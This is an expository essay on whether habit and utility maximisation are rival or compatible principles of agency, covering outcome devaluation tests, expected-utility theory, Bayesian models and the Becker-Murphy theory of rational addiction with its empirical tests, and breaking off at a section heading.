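# Habit and utility maximisation as principles of agency, and Bayesian attempts to unite them

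## What habit, utility and prediction mean in this dispute

Researchers use two principles, habit and utility maximisation, to explain why people and animals act as they do. Habit explains an action by the agent's history of doing the same thing in similar settings, while utility maximisation explains it by what the agent wants and expects. Economists give the second principle a mathematical form, in which utility is a numerical ranking of outcomes and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Economists, psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have long disagreed about which principle is more basic and whether people use both. A newer family of theories derives both from Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities in light of evidence.

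A commuter has driven to the same office for six years, turning left at a certain junction. Over one weekend her firm moves to a building across town, and the new route goes right at that junction. She has read the announcement and packed her own desk, but on Monday morning she is thinking about a meeting and turns left.

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, discuss a similar case, in which a professor heads for a door he knows is closed for renovation. They argue that the familiar surroundings bring the old response to mind directly, without needing an active goal. They oppose the view of the psychologists Kruglanski and Szumowska that goals drive all human action. On that view, the commuter still had a goal of driving the old way, and on Monday it was stronger than her new one. An economist in the tradition of Gary Becker would call the left turn a choice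 based on preferences that her past driving had shaped. A Bayesian would call it a prediction. On this view, she strongly expected to turn left there, and what she knew about the move did not outweigh that expectation.

### Three meanings of habit

The dispute is partly about what "habit" means. Becker defined habitual behaviour in 1992 as "displaying a positive relation between past and current consumption", a definition that Hodgson (2008) quotes and rejects in *Choice, Habit and Evolution*. Habit in this sense is a pattern in what someone does. Becker also holds, in *Habits, Addictions, and Traditions*, that the past influences present preferences, but his definition requires only the correlation, which can easily arise in other ways. A driver who consults a map every morning, and finds each time that the left turn is quickest, will also turn left day after day.

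Researchers on animal learning use "habit" more narrowly, for a response that no longer changes when the value of its outcome changes. The driver with the map has no habit in this sense, because she would turn right on the first Monday. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) gives two accounts of what is stored in memory when a response is a habit in this sense. The classic account is a link between a stimulus and a response that builds up with repetition. The newer one, from the study of reinforcement learning, is an estimate of the long-run reward that an action has brought. Either memory would send the commuter left on Monday, because neither includes where a left turn leads.

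The American pragmatists William James and John Dewey used "habit" in yet another sense. Dewey wrote in 1922 that the essence of habit is "an acquired predisposition to ways or modes of response", and a person can have a predisposition without showing it. The commuter keeps hers while she is on holiday, and also on Tuesday, when she turns right with some effort. Hodgson concludes that habit in this sense causes behaviour, whereas habit in Becker's sense is a set of correlated events. Fleetwood (2021), in *A definition of habit for socio-economics*, also thinks it a mistake to define habit as behaviour or as a regular conjunction of actions. However, saying that the commuter "has a disposition to turn left" may only restate that she usually turns left. To avoid this, the philosophical paper *The Significance of Habit* requires that the disposition fit some recognisable underlying system, which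 in humans is biological.

These meanings classify the same driver differently. On Tuesday the commuter breaks the correlation and responds to the new value of her destination, but her old disposition is intact and may well lead her to the old building again on Wednesday. A colleague who never saw the announcement also drives to the old building, but he needs no habit to do so, because he wants to get to work and has a false belief about where work is. "Habit" without qualification will mean the learned disposition to respond in a certain way in a certain context.

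### The outcome devaluation test

For six years, an observer could not have told whether the commuter turned left out of habit or on purpose, because either would have produced the same turn. Wood and colleagues make the same point about seatbelts, since reaching for the belt protects drivers whether or not they have safety in mind. An experimenter therefore has to separate what the agent has practised from what it now wants.

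The outcome devaluation test does this in three steps. An animal first learns to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with a toxin. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers food. Eder and Dignath explain in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* that the food is withheld because the animal could otherwise learn from it during the test. Each press would bring something unpleasant, so even an animal that had learned only a link from the lever to pressing would slow down. Without food in the test, a drop in pressing has to come from combining two things the animal learned separately, that the lever yields this food and that this food is now bad. An animal that combines them acts in a goal-directed way, while one that presses as before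 counts as habitual.

Experimenters who devalue food by letting the animal eat its fill need to control for fullness itself. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse took the test twice, once after 45 minutes with the flavour of liquid food it had worked for and once after 45 minutes with a different flavour. Fullness should reduce pressing on both days, so a difference between the days reflects the value of the flavour the mouse had worked for.

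The commuter's Monday closely matches the test. The move made the old building worthless as a destination, but she learned this from an announcement and has not yet seen the empty car park. A right turn on Thursday, after three wasted journeys, would be much weaker evidence of planning, because by then she would have experienced the bad results of taking the old route.

Persistence is harder to interpret. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) point out in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a response can look habitual when it isn't, because the outcome has kept its value for that person. The commuter's left turn, for example, may be entirely goal-directed if she likes the bakery beside the old office. Volunteers who have eaten until full may want to earn food for later, or may press keys because they are bored. A fall in the group's average rating of the food doesn't show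 that it lost value for each of them, because a few strongly affected people can lower the average. The researchers' own design replaces food with money and turns one of the outcomes into a financial loss, which is harder to want.

### What a utility function represents

The word "utility" has its own ambiguity, and it goes back to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ. It has four axioms:

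- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

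An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u such that, for every pair of lotteries L (with probabilities pᵢ) and M (with probabilities qᵢ),

L is at least as good as M exactly when Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢ u(xᵢ).

Buchak states in *Decision Theory* that the utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation. For any positive a, au + b serves as well as u, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary.

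The commuter's utilities can be derived from her preferences once arriving on time is assigned a utility of 1 and arriving an hour late a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between being ten minutes late for certain and a gamble that gets her to her desk on time with probability 0.8 and an hour late otherwise, then being ten minutes late has a utility of 0.8. This number summarises her preferences, and finding it doesn't require looking inside her head. Her other preferences must be consistent with it. A motorway that gets her there on time nine days in ten, and an hour late on the tenth, has an expected utility of 0.9, so she must prefer it to a back road that always makes her ten minutes late.

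The theorem implies nothing about how the agent chooses. Three drivers who rank the lotteries alike have the same utility function, even if one calculates expectations, another follows her father's advice and the third relies on well-trained reflexes. A similar theorem by Leonard Savage derives the agent's probabilities as well as her utilities from her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants that these derived functions need not match her actual beliefs and desires, but adds that inference to the best explanation seems to favour the view that they do. Buchak distinguishes formalists, for whom utility refers to nothing real, from psychological realists, who take it to correspond to something in the mind, such as strength of desire. The realists may be right, but the theorem alone does not establish their view.

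The theorem also leaves open whether anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms, and what happens to people whose preferences do not, beyond their having no utility function of this kind. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* argues that neither this theorem nor the better-known theorems related to it show that such people are liable to follow a strategy when a plainly better one is available.

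Whether behaviour can count against utility maximisation depends on what may count as an outcome. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, namely one that rates that history above all others. If a left turn at the junction can be an outcome, then Monday's slip maximised utility, and so would anything else the commuter did. Wood and colleagues make a similar objection to the leftover goal, since a defender can always infer another goal, however many a researcher rules out. If the outcomes are fixed in advance as times of arrival at work, the hypothesis has content, and Monday's slip counts against it unless its defender adds a further assumption, such as that paying attention lowers utility.

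Many economists would say that they were never studying the process. An as-if model is meant only to predict choices, and the standard defence of such models is Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). His example is an expert billiard player, whose shots match the physicist's formulas. In the passage that Evonomics reproduces, Friedman denies that the hypothesis requires players who "can or do go through the process described". They need only reach essentially the same result, which they must do to be experts. The Evonomics writer objects that the analogy conveys nothing about billiard players. That is true, and Friedman could accept it. The commuter is a harder case for him. A model of a calculating driver and a model of a driver who repeats herself give the same predictions every morning for six years, but different ones for the first Monday after the move. So even someone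 who cares only about prediction has a reason to care about the process, if the predictions need to hold when circumstances change.

The inference fails in the other direction too. The economists Gul and Pesendorfer, in a passage that Econlib (2006) quotes with some approval, imagine finding that drug addicts' purchases satisfy a standard axiom of consistency. It would not follow from addicts maximising some utility function that the brain has no separate functions behind their choices.

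### Bayes' rule, divergence and predictive processing

The Bayesian theories also rely on Bayes' rule, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and predictive processing. The first two are mathematics, which all sides accept, but predictive processing is a theory about the brain and may be false.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after some data d have come in:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d).

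The prior P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before the data are seen, and the likelihood P(d | h) is the probability of the data if h is true. Theorists apply Bayes' rule to action by treating the desired outcome as data and asking which action would explain it. Suppose that six years of driving have given the commuter a prior of 0.95 for turning left and 0.05 for turning right. She would reach work on time with probability 0.9 after a right turn and 0.09 after a left turn, which she would have to notice and undo. Conditional on arriving on time, the probability of the left turn is 0.0855 / (0.0855 + 0.045), or about 0.66. The left turn is still more probable, even though the right turn is ten times as likely to get her to work on time. With an even prior, the probability of the left turn would be about 0.09. Several Bayesian models identify habit with a prior of this kind, but that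 claim needs separate evidence because the rule applies to any prior, whatever its source.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution, q, departs from another, p:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / p(x)], in bits.

The divergence is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the commuter's prior, p, is 0.95 left and 0.05 right. If she now turns left with probability 0.9, the divergence is only 0.03 bits. If she turns right with probability 0.9, as her new destination requires, it is 3.43 bits. Swapping q and p in the second case gives 2.88 bits, so their order matters and the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Some theories treat it as a penalty for departing from habit. Active inference, a Bayesian theory of perception and action, uses it to compare the outcomes a course of action would bring with the outcomes the agent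 prefers. This comparison is one part of a score called expected free energy.

According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the errors in those predictions. It can revise a prediction or act to make it come true. As the commuter nears the junction, her brain predicts the pull of the wheel to the left and then the usual row of shops. She turns left, the shops appear, and there is no error to correct. This would explain how such a slip can last for miles, because nothing along the old route is unexpected until the empty car park. In active inference, a mathematical version of this idea, perception and action both minimise variational free energy, a computable upper bound on how surprising the agent's observations are under its own model of the world. Its proponents still have to account for the different kinds of behaviour that learning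 theorists describe, and *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* goes through them, from innate reflexes and Pavlovian conditioning to goal-directed and habitual control.

### Three ways to be compatible

Whether habit and utility maximisation are compatible depends on what "compatible" means. It may mean only that habitual behaviour can be described as maximising something. Such a description is always possible if the habitual act itself may count as an outcome. Otherwise, it depends on the behaviour.

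Uniting habit and utility may mean finding a shared mechanism, a single process that produces both practised and purposeful action. In Hommel's proposal, as Melnikoff and colleagues summarise it, people have a broad goal of acting quickly and easily. Practice makes actions quicker and easier, so this goal favours practised actions without a second system for habits. Wood and colleagues instead hold that habits and goals are separate systems that interact. Lesions, reaction times and devaluation tests all provide evidence on this question, while finding a utility function that fits the choices provides hardly any.

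Or the question may be about good design, and whether an agent with limited time, memory and energy ought to form habits. Hodgson notes that the human brain makes up less than two per cent of body weight but uses up to twenty per cent of the calories, so a crude store of past experience that takes little energy to use has a lot to recommend it. The commuter made roughly 1,380 morning drives in six years. If deciding at the junction took five seconds of attention, habit saved her nearly two hours in total, while Monday's mistake lost her perhaps forty minutes. If her firm had moved every month, the same habit would have lost her far more time than it saved.

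Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Two separate brain systems could together produce choices that satisfy every axiom, and a sensible designer might build two systems on purpose. A single system could still produce circular preferences. An agent with the best habits its limited resources allow will sometimes get a worse outcome than was available, as the commuter did.

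The parties often answer different questions without noticing. Wood and colleagues do contradict Kruglanski and Szumowska, since both sides make claims about mechanism. Hodgson and Becker may not contradict each other. Hodgson complains that Becker never made clear what kind of thing his preference function was meant to be, and asks what neural and psychological mechanisms lie beneath it. This is a serious objection if Becker was proposing a mechanism, but he did not need to answer it if he was offering an as-if model in Friedman's manner. Similarly, a Bayesian who finds a prior and a set of preferred outcomes that reproduce the commuter's driving has so far only described it. To call this description the mechanism, she needs evidence that the commuter's brain works that way.

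## The case that habits are chosen

Gary Becker came to think that people choose their habits, but in 1962, as Hodgson notes, he treated habit and rational choice as rival explanations of economic behaviour. He later treated habit as a feature of preferences. A woman who smoked yesterday gets more out of a cigarette today than she would if she had never started, so she buys another packet, and an economist can explain that purchase like any other. By 1992 he was arguing that rational choice explains habit, by which he meant a pattern in what people consume.

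Becker and George Stigler introduced the model behind this argument in 1977. Becker and Murphy (1988) developed it in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, where they claimed that even strong addictions usually come from people who look ahead and maximise utility with stable preferences. They argued that people also get addicted to work, music, television, religion and other people. Rational choice theory would have little left to explain if all of these addictions needed a separate theory.

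A smoker's preferences can be stable even if she craves cigarettes more each month. Her utility function has her smoking history as one of its inputs, so her cravings can change as her history grows while the function stays the same.

### A stock of past consumption

Becker and Murphy summarise that history in a single number, S, which they call consumption capital. Utility at any moment is u(y, c, S), where c is consumption of the habit-forming good and y is consumption of everything else. Leaving aside money spent on speeding up recovery, the stock changes at the rate

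dS/dt = c − δS.

Each cigarette adds to the stock, and the effects of old ones wear off at the depreciation rate δ. The consumer picks a lifetime plan within her budget that maximises the sum of her utilities, with future utility discounted at a rate σ.

The stock can affect her in two ways. With a harmful good, a larger stock lowers her utility from any given amount of smoking, which is a form of tolerance. It can also raise the marginal utility of smoking, meaning the benefit of one more cigarette. It might seem that the second effect is enough to make a habit, but a consumer who looks ahead has a reason to hold back. The full price of a cigarette to her is the shop price plus the money value of the harm it will do later, and that harm can grow as the stock grows. She smokes more after smoking more only if the extra benefit outruns the rise in the full price. Becker and Murphy derive the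 exact condition:

(σ + 2δ) u_cS > −u_SS.

Here u_cS measures how much a larger stock raises the marginal utility of consumption, and −u_SS measures how quickly the marginal value of the stock falls as the stock grows. Both include the indirect effects through earnings and other spending. When the inequality holds, consumption today raises consumption tomorrow. Economists call this adjacent complementarity, and Becker and Murphy use it to define potential addiction.

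A large σ makes the inequality easier to satisfy. This implies, plausibly, that people who care little about the future are more prone to harmful addictions. A patient person can also satisfy the inequality if past smoking increases the appeal of present smoking enough.

### A smoker who looks back and a smoker who looks ahead

A simple case shows how the model works. Let S be last month's consumption, and let utility this month be

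c(1 + 0.5S) − c²/2 − pc,

where p is the price. A short-sighted consumer maximises this month's utility and ignores later months. She consumes until the marginal utility, 1 + 0.5S − c, equals the price, which gives

c = 1 − p + 0.5S.

At a price of 0.5, her consumption settles at 1, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If the price rises to 0.75, she cuts back to 0.75 in the first month. That leaves her with a smaller stock, so she consumes 0.625 in the second month and 0.5625 in the third, and approaches 0.5. Her consumption eventually falls by twice as much as it did in the first month. This looks like a habit slowly wearing off, though she maximises utility every month.

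To see what foresight adds, suppose that smoking also does damage the month after, which takes 0.5S off utility. The short-sighted consumer's choices stay the same, since by the time she feels the damage she can no longer change S. A far-sighted consumer takes it into account. If she values next month's utility at half of this month's (a steep discount, but one that keeps the numbers simple), her best plan satisfies

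c_t = 0.75 − p_t + 0.5c_{t−1} + 0.25c_{t+1}.

Next month's consumption now appears on the right-hand side. If she is going to smoke a lot next month, she has a reason to smoke now, because doing so will make those later cigarettes more enjoyable. She too settles at 1 when the price is 0.5, so nobody could tell the two consumers apart until the price changed.

| Consumption, starting from 1 | Short-sighted | Far-sighted |
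|---|---|---|
| First month of a permanent price rise to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Long run after that rise | 0.50 | 0 |
| The month of a rise that lasts one month only | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| The month before a permanent rise that she knows is coming | 1 | 0.88 |

The far-sighted consumer gradually quits smoking altogether. She also responds more to a permanent price rise than to a temporary one, as Becker and Murphy predict for addicts in general, whereas the short-sighted consumer makes the same initial cut in both cases. The last row matters most for testing the theory, because only a consumer who looks ahead smokes less before the price changes.

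Stronger habits can be unstable. If 1.2 replaces 0.5 in the short-sighted consumer's utility and the price is 1.1, her rule becomes c = 1.2S − 0.1. If she starts at exactly 0.5, she stays there. From 0.6 her consumption rises to 0.62, then 0.644, and keeps rising, while from 0.4 it falls gradually to zero. Becker and Murphy regard such unstable points as essential to understanding addiction. A divorce or a lost job may push someone past such a point, and the addiction then outlasts the trouble that started it. Becker and Murphy add a curve to the model so that consumption levels off at a high amount instead of growing for ever. The population should then divide into heavy users and abstainers, with few people in between, and they cite cigarettes and cocaine as goods that fit this pattern. The model also implies that people end strong addictions abruptly, by going "cold turkey".

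### The test on cigarettes

Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, took the far-sighted consumer's equation to data. In general form, and in the simplest case where the stock is just last period's consumption, it is

c_t = a + θc_{t−1} + βθc_{t+1} − bp_t,

where β is the weight the consumer gives to next period's utility. A positive θ indicates that past smoking encourages present smoking. A positive coefficient on future consumption indicates foresight, and dividing it by θ should recover β.

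The equation can't just be fitted to sales figures, because anything that makes people smoke more for several years running, such as a fashion, will link this year's smoking to next year's whether or not anyone looks ahead. Becker and colleagues therefore used prices in other years as instruments, since these should affect smoking in those years but have no other connection with smoking now. Using sales and prices across the US states from 1955 to 1985, they found, in effect, that Americans smoke less this year when cigarettes will cost more next year. They also estimated that the long-run response to price is almost twice the short-run response, so a rise in the federal tax would bring in considerably less extra revenue in the long run than at first.

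The second finding is useful to a finance ministry but is not evidence of foresight, because the short-sighted consumer above also has a long-run response twice as large as her immediate one. The case for forward-looking choice depends on the response to future prices, since a smoker who only repeats her past behaviour cannot respond to a price she has not yet faced.

### Is milk addictive?

Auld and Grootendorst's *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (2004) applied the same method to goods that hardly anyone thinks are addictive. In aggregate data, milk, eggs and oranges all appeared rationally addictive. According to Dragone and Raggi's *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox* (2021), the Canadian figures made milk look more addictive than smoking.

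This can happen even when nobody is addicted or looks ahead. Suppose that milk drinking varies only because of slow-moving influences, such as the number of children in the country, and that 90 per cent of any departure from normal carries over to the next year. In a regression of this year's departure on last year's and next year's, each will get a coefficient of 0.9 / (1 + 0.9²), or about 0.5. Interpreted using the cigarette equation, these coefficients would imply that milk drinkers are addicted and care about next year exactly as much as this one.

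Auld and Grootendorst's simulations showed that instruments, which are supposed to prevent this mistake, often fail to. Estimates were likely to show addiction where there was none when consumption was highly persistent, when even a small part of the variation in price was a response to demand, or when the economist used more instruments than the equation needed. They concluded that economists will often be unable to distinguish rational addiction from ordinary persistence using data of this kind.

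Dragone and Raggi defend the theory and attribute the problem to the equation. The best plan must satisfy it, but infinitely many bad plans do too. In the example above, the far-sighted consumer's equation also allows paths on which consumption multiplies by about 3.4 every month, which no sensible person would follow. Dragone and Raggi rule out the explosive paths first and estimate the one that remains. On that path, consumption depends on last year's consumption and on present and future prices, but no longer on future consumption, which was the source of much of the trouble. When they simulated consumers who had persistent tastes but no foresight, this version did not wrongly classify them as addicts. They then re-estimated demand from the same Canadian data.

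| Good | Last year's consumption | This year's price | Next year's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 | −0.093 | −0.140 (standard error 0.015) |
| Milk | 0.772 | −0.478 | 0.285 (0.169) |
| Eggs | 0.832 | −0.087 | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.751 | −0.634 | 0.136 (0.120) |

Only cigarettes show a statistically significant response to next year's price, and Dragone and Raggi conclude that only cigarettes are rationally addictive. Their test improves on a method that could not distinguish cigarettes from milk, but it separates the two only narrowly. The coefficient for milk is twice as large as the one for cigarettes, and it is insignificant only because the estimate is imprecise. It is positive, but the theory allows either sign because people may stock up before a price rise. With a somewhat more precise estimate of the same size, milk would also have counted as rationally addictive.

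The first column is a problem for Becker's 1992 definition. All four goods show a strong positive relation between past and current consumption, so by that definition Canadians have a milk habit nearly as strong as their cigarette habit. We can't tell from the number whether the cause is taste, routine, family size or the layout of the supermarket. Nobody observes the stock S either, so economists usually work with only those conditions for a best plan that contain observable quantities. Biørn (2009) argues that this makes it hard to recover the consumer's preferences or to test whether an addictive stock exists.

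### Taxes that smokers could see coming

Even if the equation is sound, it assumes that smokers know next year's price. Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), checked whether American smokers could have known it. States enacted only eight of the 160 changes in their cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996 a year or more before they took effect. To adjust to the other 152 a year early, smokers would have had to forecast state politics well.

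Gruber and Köszegi had a second reason to doubt the 1994 result. If taxes rise fastest in the states where smoking is falling fastest, higher taxes next year will go with less smoking this year even if nobody is thinking about next year. When they replaced prices with taxes in the original analysis, the result reversed over the original period, so that higher taxes next year went with more smoking this year. Allowing each state its own trend also reversed it.

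Gruber and Köszegi's own test is closer to the last row of the consumer example. They looked up when each state passed a tax rise and when it took effect, and studied the months in between, when smokers could know about the rise but were not yet paying it. Sales figures would have been misleading because people can stockpile before a tax rise, so they also used birth records from 1989 to 1996, which include how much each mother smoked. With roughly four million births a year, they had about 5,300 mothers for a typical state and month. Smoking fell after states announced the rises but before they took effect.

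New mothers are not typical smokers, and pregnancy gives them unusual reasons to plan. Still, this is much better evidence of foresight than the annual data, because the smokers had something definite to foresee. It rules out a purely backward-looking account of these women's smoking.

This evidence doesn't establish that the smokers were carrying out a consistent plan. Gruber and Köszegi also built a model in which the smoker gives extra weight to the present. She sincerely prefers to quit next month, but when next month arrives she prefers to put it off again. She looks ahead and maximises at every moment, but her ranking of the same plans changes over time, so no single utility function represents it. She also responds to announced taxes, so much like Becker and Murphy's addict that Gruber and Köszegi could not tell the two apart with their data. They preferred the model of the inconsistent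 smoker because people often fail to quit when they say they want to, and look for devices to control themselves.

The choice between the two models greatly affects how heavily a government should tax cigarettes. If smokers follow consistent plans, the tax should reflect only the harm that smoking does to other people. If they don't, it should also reflect the harm they do to themselves against their own long-term wishes. Gruber and Köszegi put that harm at around $30 a packet, a hundred times the harm to others. In their simulations, even modest inconsistency raises the best tax by at least a dollar a packet.

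Other studies find that addiction makes people more sensitive to price. Gordon and Sun (2014), in *A Dynamic Model of Rational Addiction*, assume forward-looking addiction and estimate that cigarette purchases respond about 35 per cent more to price when the model includes it. Some of the policies they examined increased smoking because smokers switched from single packets to cheaper cartons. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* also reports that more addicted people respond more to price in the long run than less addicted people. This agrees with the calculation for the short-sighted consumer, for whom each cut in consumption makes the next one easier. The same study finds larger long-run responses among more short-sighted people, the reverse of the pattern in the table of two consumers. The theory allows for this if the damage from smoking accelerates as the stock grows,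 whereas the example made the damage strictly proportional to the stock. Because the theory is compatible with either result, this finding is only weak evidence for it.

### How strong are consumption habits?

Macroeconomists use a similar idea for spending in general. In a common version, a household's utility depends on c_t − hc_{t−1}, where c_t is its consumption in period t and h measures the strength of its habit, with zero meaning no habit. The household therefore benefits only from consumption above a fraction h of last period's. If h = 0.6, a household that spent 100 last year gets the same utility from spending 60 this year as a household without habits gets from spending nothing.

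Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2017), in *Habit formation in consumption*, collected 597 estimates of habit strength from 81 studies. The mean was 0.4, but estimates averaged 0.6 in studies of national data and 0.1 in studies of individual households. The gap was still 0.5 after Havranek and colleagues controlled for 30 features of the studies. Selective publication is an unlikely explanation, since an earlier version of the paper, with 567 estimates, found no sign of it.

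A gap of this size is a problem for anyone who takes h to describe a person's preferences, because national accounts don't have preferences. One possible cause is that national spending changes more smoothly than the spending of individual households. Suppose that no household has any habits, but that each quarter only a new random three in ten revise their spending to take account of news. Good news then raises national spending by 30 per cent of its full effect in the first quarter, a further 21 per cent in the second and a further 14.7 per cent in the third, so each increase is 0.7 times the one before. An economist looking at the total would see strong persistence, even though each household moved to its new level in a single step. In *International Evidence on Sticky Consumption Growth*, Carroll, Slacalek and Sommer estimate persistence of about 0.7 on average across thirteen advanced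 economies. They call it "stickiness" and note only that researchers sometimes interpret it as habit.

The household figure may be too low. People misreport their spending in surveys, and an error in one period makes growth appear to reverse in the next, which can hide a habit. Bulk buying can do the same, because a family that fills the freezer in May buys less in June. This might explain why, in another working version by Havranek, Rusnak and Sokolova (2015), the evidence for habits weakened when researchers used higher-frequency data. In the same version, estimates are much larger for "external" habits, in which people measure their consumption against that of others, than for "internal" ones, in which they measure it against their own past. A wish to keep up with the neighbours may matter a great deal in an economy, but it is not a disposition learned by repetition. The household evidence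 therefore supports at most a weak habit in spending as a whole, though people could still have strong habits for particular goods such as cigarettes.

### From consistency to cause

Becker and Murphy showed that behaviour can be persistent, slow to adjust and even self-destructive without departing from utility maximisation. A heroin user's escalating purchases therefore don't prove that he isn't maximising anything, though it was natural to think so before their work. This result is substantial, but it shows only that maximisation can produce such behaviour, and other processes can too. The short-sighted consumer's rule was c = 1 − p + 0.5S. A smoker might follow exactly the same rule without comparing any utilities if familiar surroundings prompted him to smoke in proportion to last month's smoking and he bought less when his money ran short.

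Evidence of foresight counts against that man, at least as a description of the mothers in the birth records. A lack of foresight would not have counted against maximisation, though, because Becker and Murphy's concept of rationality, which they openly call weak, includes people who ignore the future entirely. The future-price tests are therefore evidence about how far ahead people look, and a consumer who fails them still counts as a short-sighted maximiser. Hodgson goes further and argues that choosing itself depends on habits the chooser already has.

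The theory also doesn't easily explain habits like the commuter's drive to her old office. In Becker and Murphy's model, past consumption leads people to repeat a choice by making it more worthwhile. But on the Monday after the move, six years of left turns had not made another one worth anything to her, and she would have paid to avoid it. An economist can add the effort of paying attention to the model and call the mistake a reasonable risk. The mistake is then explained by that effort rather than by the stock of past consumption.

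## The case that habit comes before choice

Around the turn of the twentieth century, the pragmatists William James and John Dewey and the economist Thorstein Veblen held that people can deliberate and choose only because they already have habits. Hodgson has revived their view as an alternative to Becker's. A pragmatist can readily explain the commuter's left turn on Monday, which Becker's model has trouble explaining, because she was used to turning left and nothing stopped her. It is harder for a pragmatist to explain how she managed to turn right on Tuesday.

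### Bundles of habits

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James described living creatures as "bundles of habits". He used "habit" broadly, to include inborn instincts and some of what most people would call acts of reason. He thought habits had a physical cause. In a passage that Costa and Caldas (2011) quote in *Claiming Choice for Institutional Economics*, he compares the nervous system to a set of paths, which nerve currents deepen a little each time they pass. Repetition would strengthen such a path whether or not the action had turned out well.

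James also called habit the "enormous fly-wheel of society", because it keeps fishermen at sea through the winter and miners underground. A miner may also stay because he has rent to pay, and James's examples don't separate habit from financial need. But James thought people could choose their habits, and he urged his readers to make as many useful actions automatic as they could, as early as they could.

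In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), Dewey argued that deliberation begins when an old habit and a new impulse block each other and action stops. The person then tries out each course of action in imagination, in a "dramatic rehearsal", and reacts to what she imagines. On Tuesday the commuter might picture the usual row of shops and then the empty car park, which puts her off. She might then picture the new route and find nothing wrong with it. For Dewey, choice occurs when some habit, or some combination of habits and impulses, is no longer blocked and she can act again. Another habit supplies the force to hold back the old one, so she needs no separate faculty of reason to do it.

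Dewey thought that people often start deliberating without any rate at which they would give up one thing they want for another, because they don't yet know what their conflicting tendencies amount to. They may also revise their ends, as well as their means, as they deliberate. An economist might answer that the commuter was comparing the utilities of two routes, but utility theory can handle incompatible wants only if the person has such a rate. If Dewey is right, the completeness axiom can fail just when people have to think hard, and a utility function fitted afterwards describes where deliberation ended up. He offered this as a description of ordinary experience and did not test it by experiment.

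In a better-known attack, Veblen mocked the economists in 1898 for picturing man as "a lightning calculator of pleasures and pains", pushed about by stimuli that "leave him intact". Brette, Lazaric and Vieira da Silva (2017), who quote the passage in *Habit, decision making, and rationality*, think the speed of the calculation mattered less to Veblen than the continuity of a person's life. Habits that someone picks up in one activity affect all her others, so no choice is independent of her past. This criticism applies only partly to Becker's smoker, since each cigarette changes what she will want next, though her underlying utility function stays intact.

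### Dispositions and memory

Hodgson uses these ideas to make four arguments against Becker. The definitional argument starts from his distinction between habit as a disposition and habit as correlated behaviour. Becker can derive every habit from choice only because he counts habits as behaviour and treats behaviour as chosen. He can't do the same with dispositions, because people also acquire them from things they did on instinct or were forced to do. This means Becker can't derive habits from choice by definition alone, but it doesn't show that habits come first. Someone who practises the piano every day is choosing to acquire a disposition, and Hodgson accepts that rational choices can lead to habits.

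One argument for putting habit first is that a habit would take up far less memory than a utility function. Becker wrote of stable "meta preferences" that take in a person's experiences at different times. In *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2003) estimate what storing these preferences would require. If a person lives for 30,000 days and makes 10,000 decisions a day, each involving 10,000 variables, her utility function would need 3 × 10¹² inputs, which they think is probably more than a brain can handle.

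The calculation is a fair objection to Becker's description of meta-preferences, but not to the model he built with Murphy. In that model, a smoker's consumption capital is a single number, which also takes up hardly any memory. She would struggle to work out the best plan for the rest of her life, a task that demands calculation more than memory.

Economists can also include limits on memory and attention in the maximisation problem and ask what an agent with those limits should do. In *Reclaiming Habit for Institutional Economics* (2004), Hodgson quotes the economist Robert Frank, who argued that relying on habit is "fully rational" when cognitive capacity is scarce. Hodgson replies that scarcity can't explain why people learn their shortcuts instead of inheriting them. Why people learn them is a good question, but whatever the answer, the shortcuts could be an excellent way to deal with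 limited memory and attention.

### Calculation as a practised skill

According to the dependence argument, people calculate by habit. Calculating means following rules, and Hodgson argues that people can use these rules only once they are ingrained. Otherwise they would have to decide to apply each rule, and would need another rule to make that decision, and so on without end. They also think in a language and with categories that they learned long ago. Hodgson concludes that rational choices always rely on prior habits.

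The commuter could not have read the announcement or planned a new route without skills she had practised for years. But those skills differ from the habit that sent her left, because she can use them wherever she wants to go, while the habit produced one particular action at one junction. So although she needs habits to choose, it doesn't follow that they make the choice for her.

Costa and Caldas point out that Dewey similarly distinguished routine habit from intelligent habit, such as a violinist's technique. This distinction makes his view more plausible but also easier for an economist to accept, because if calculating costs and benefits can be an intelligent habit, people may maximise utility by habit.

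### Instinct, habit and reason

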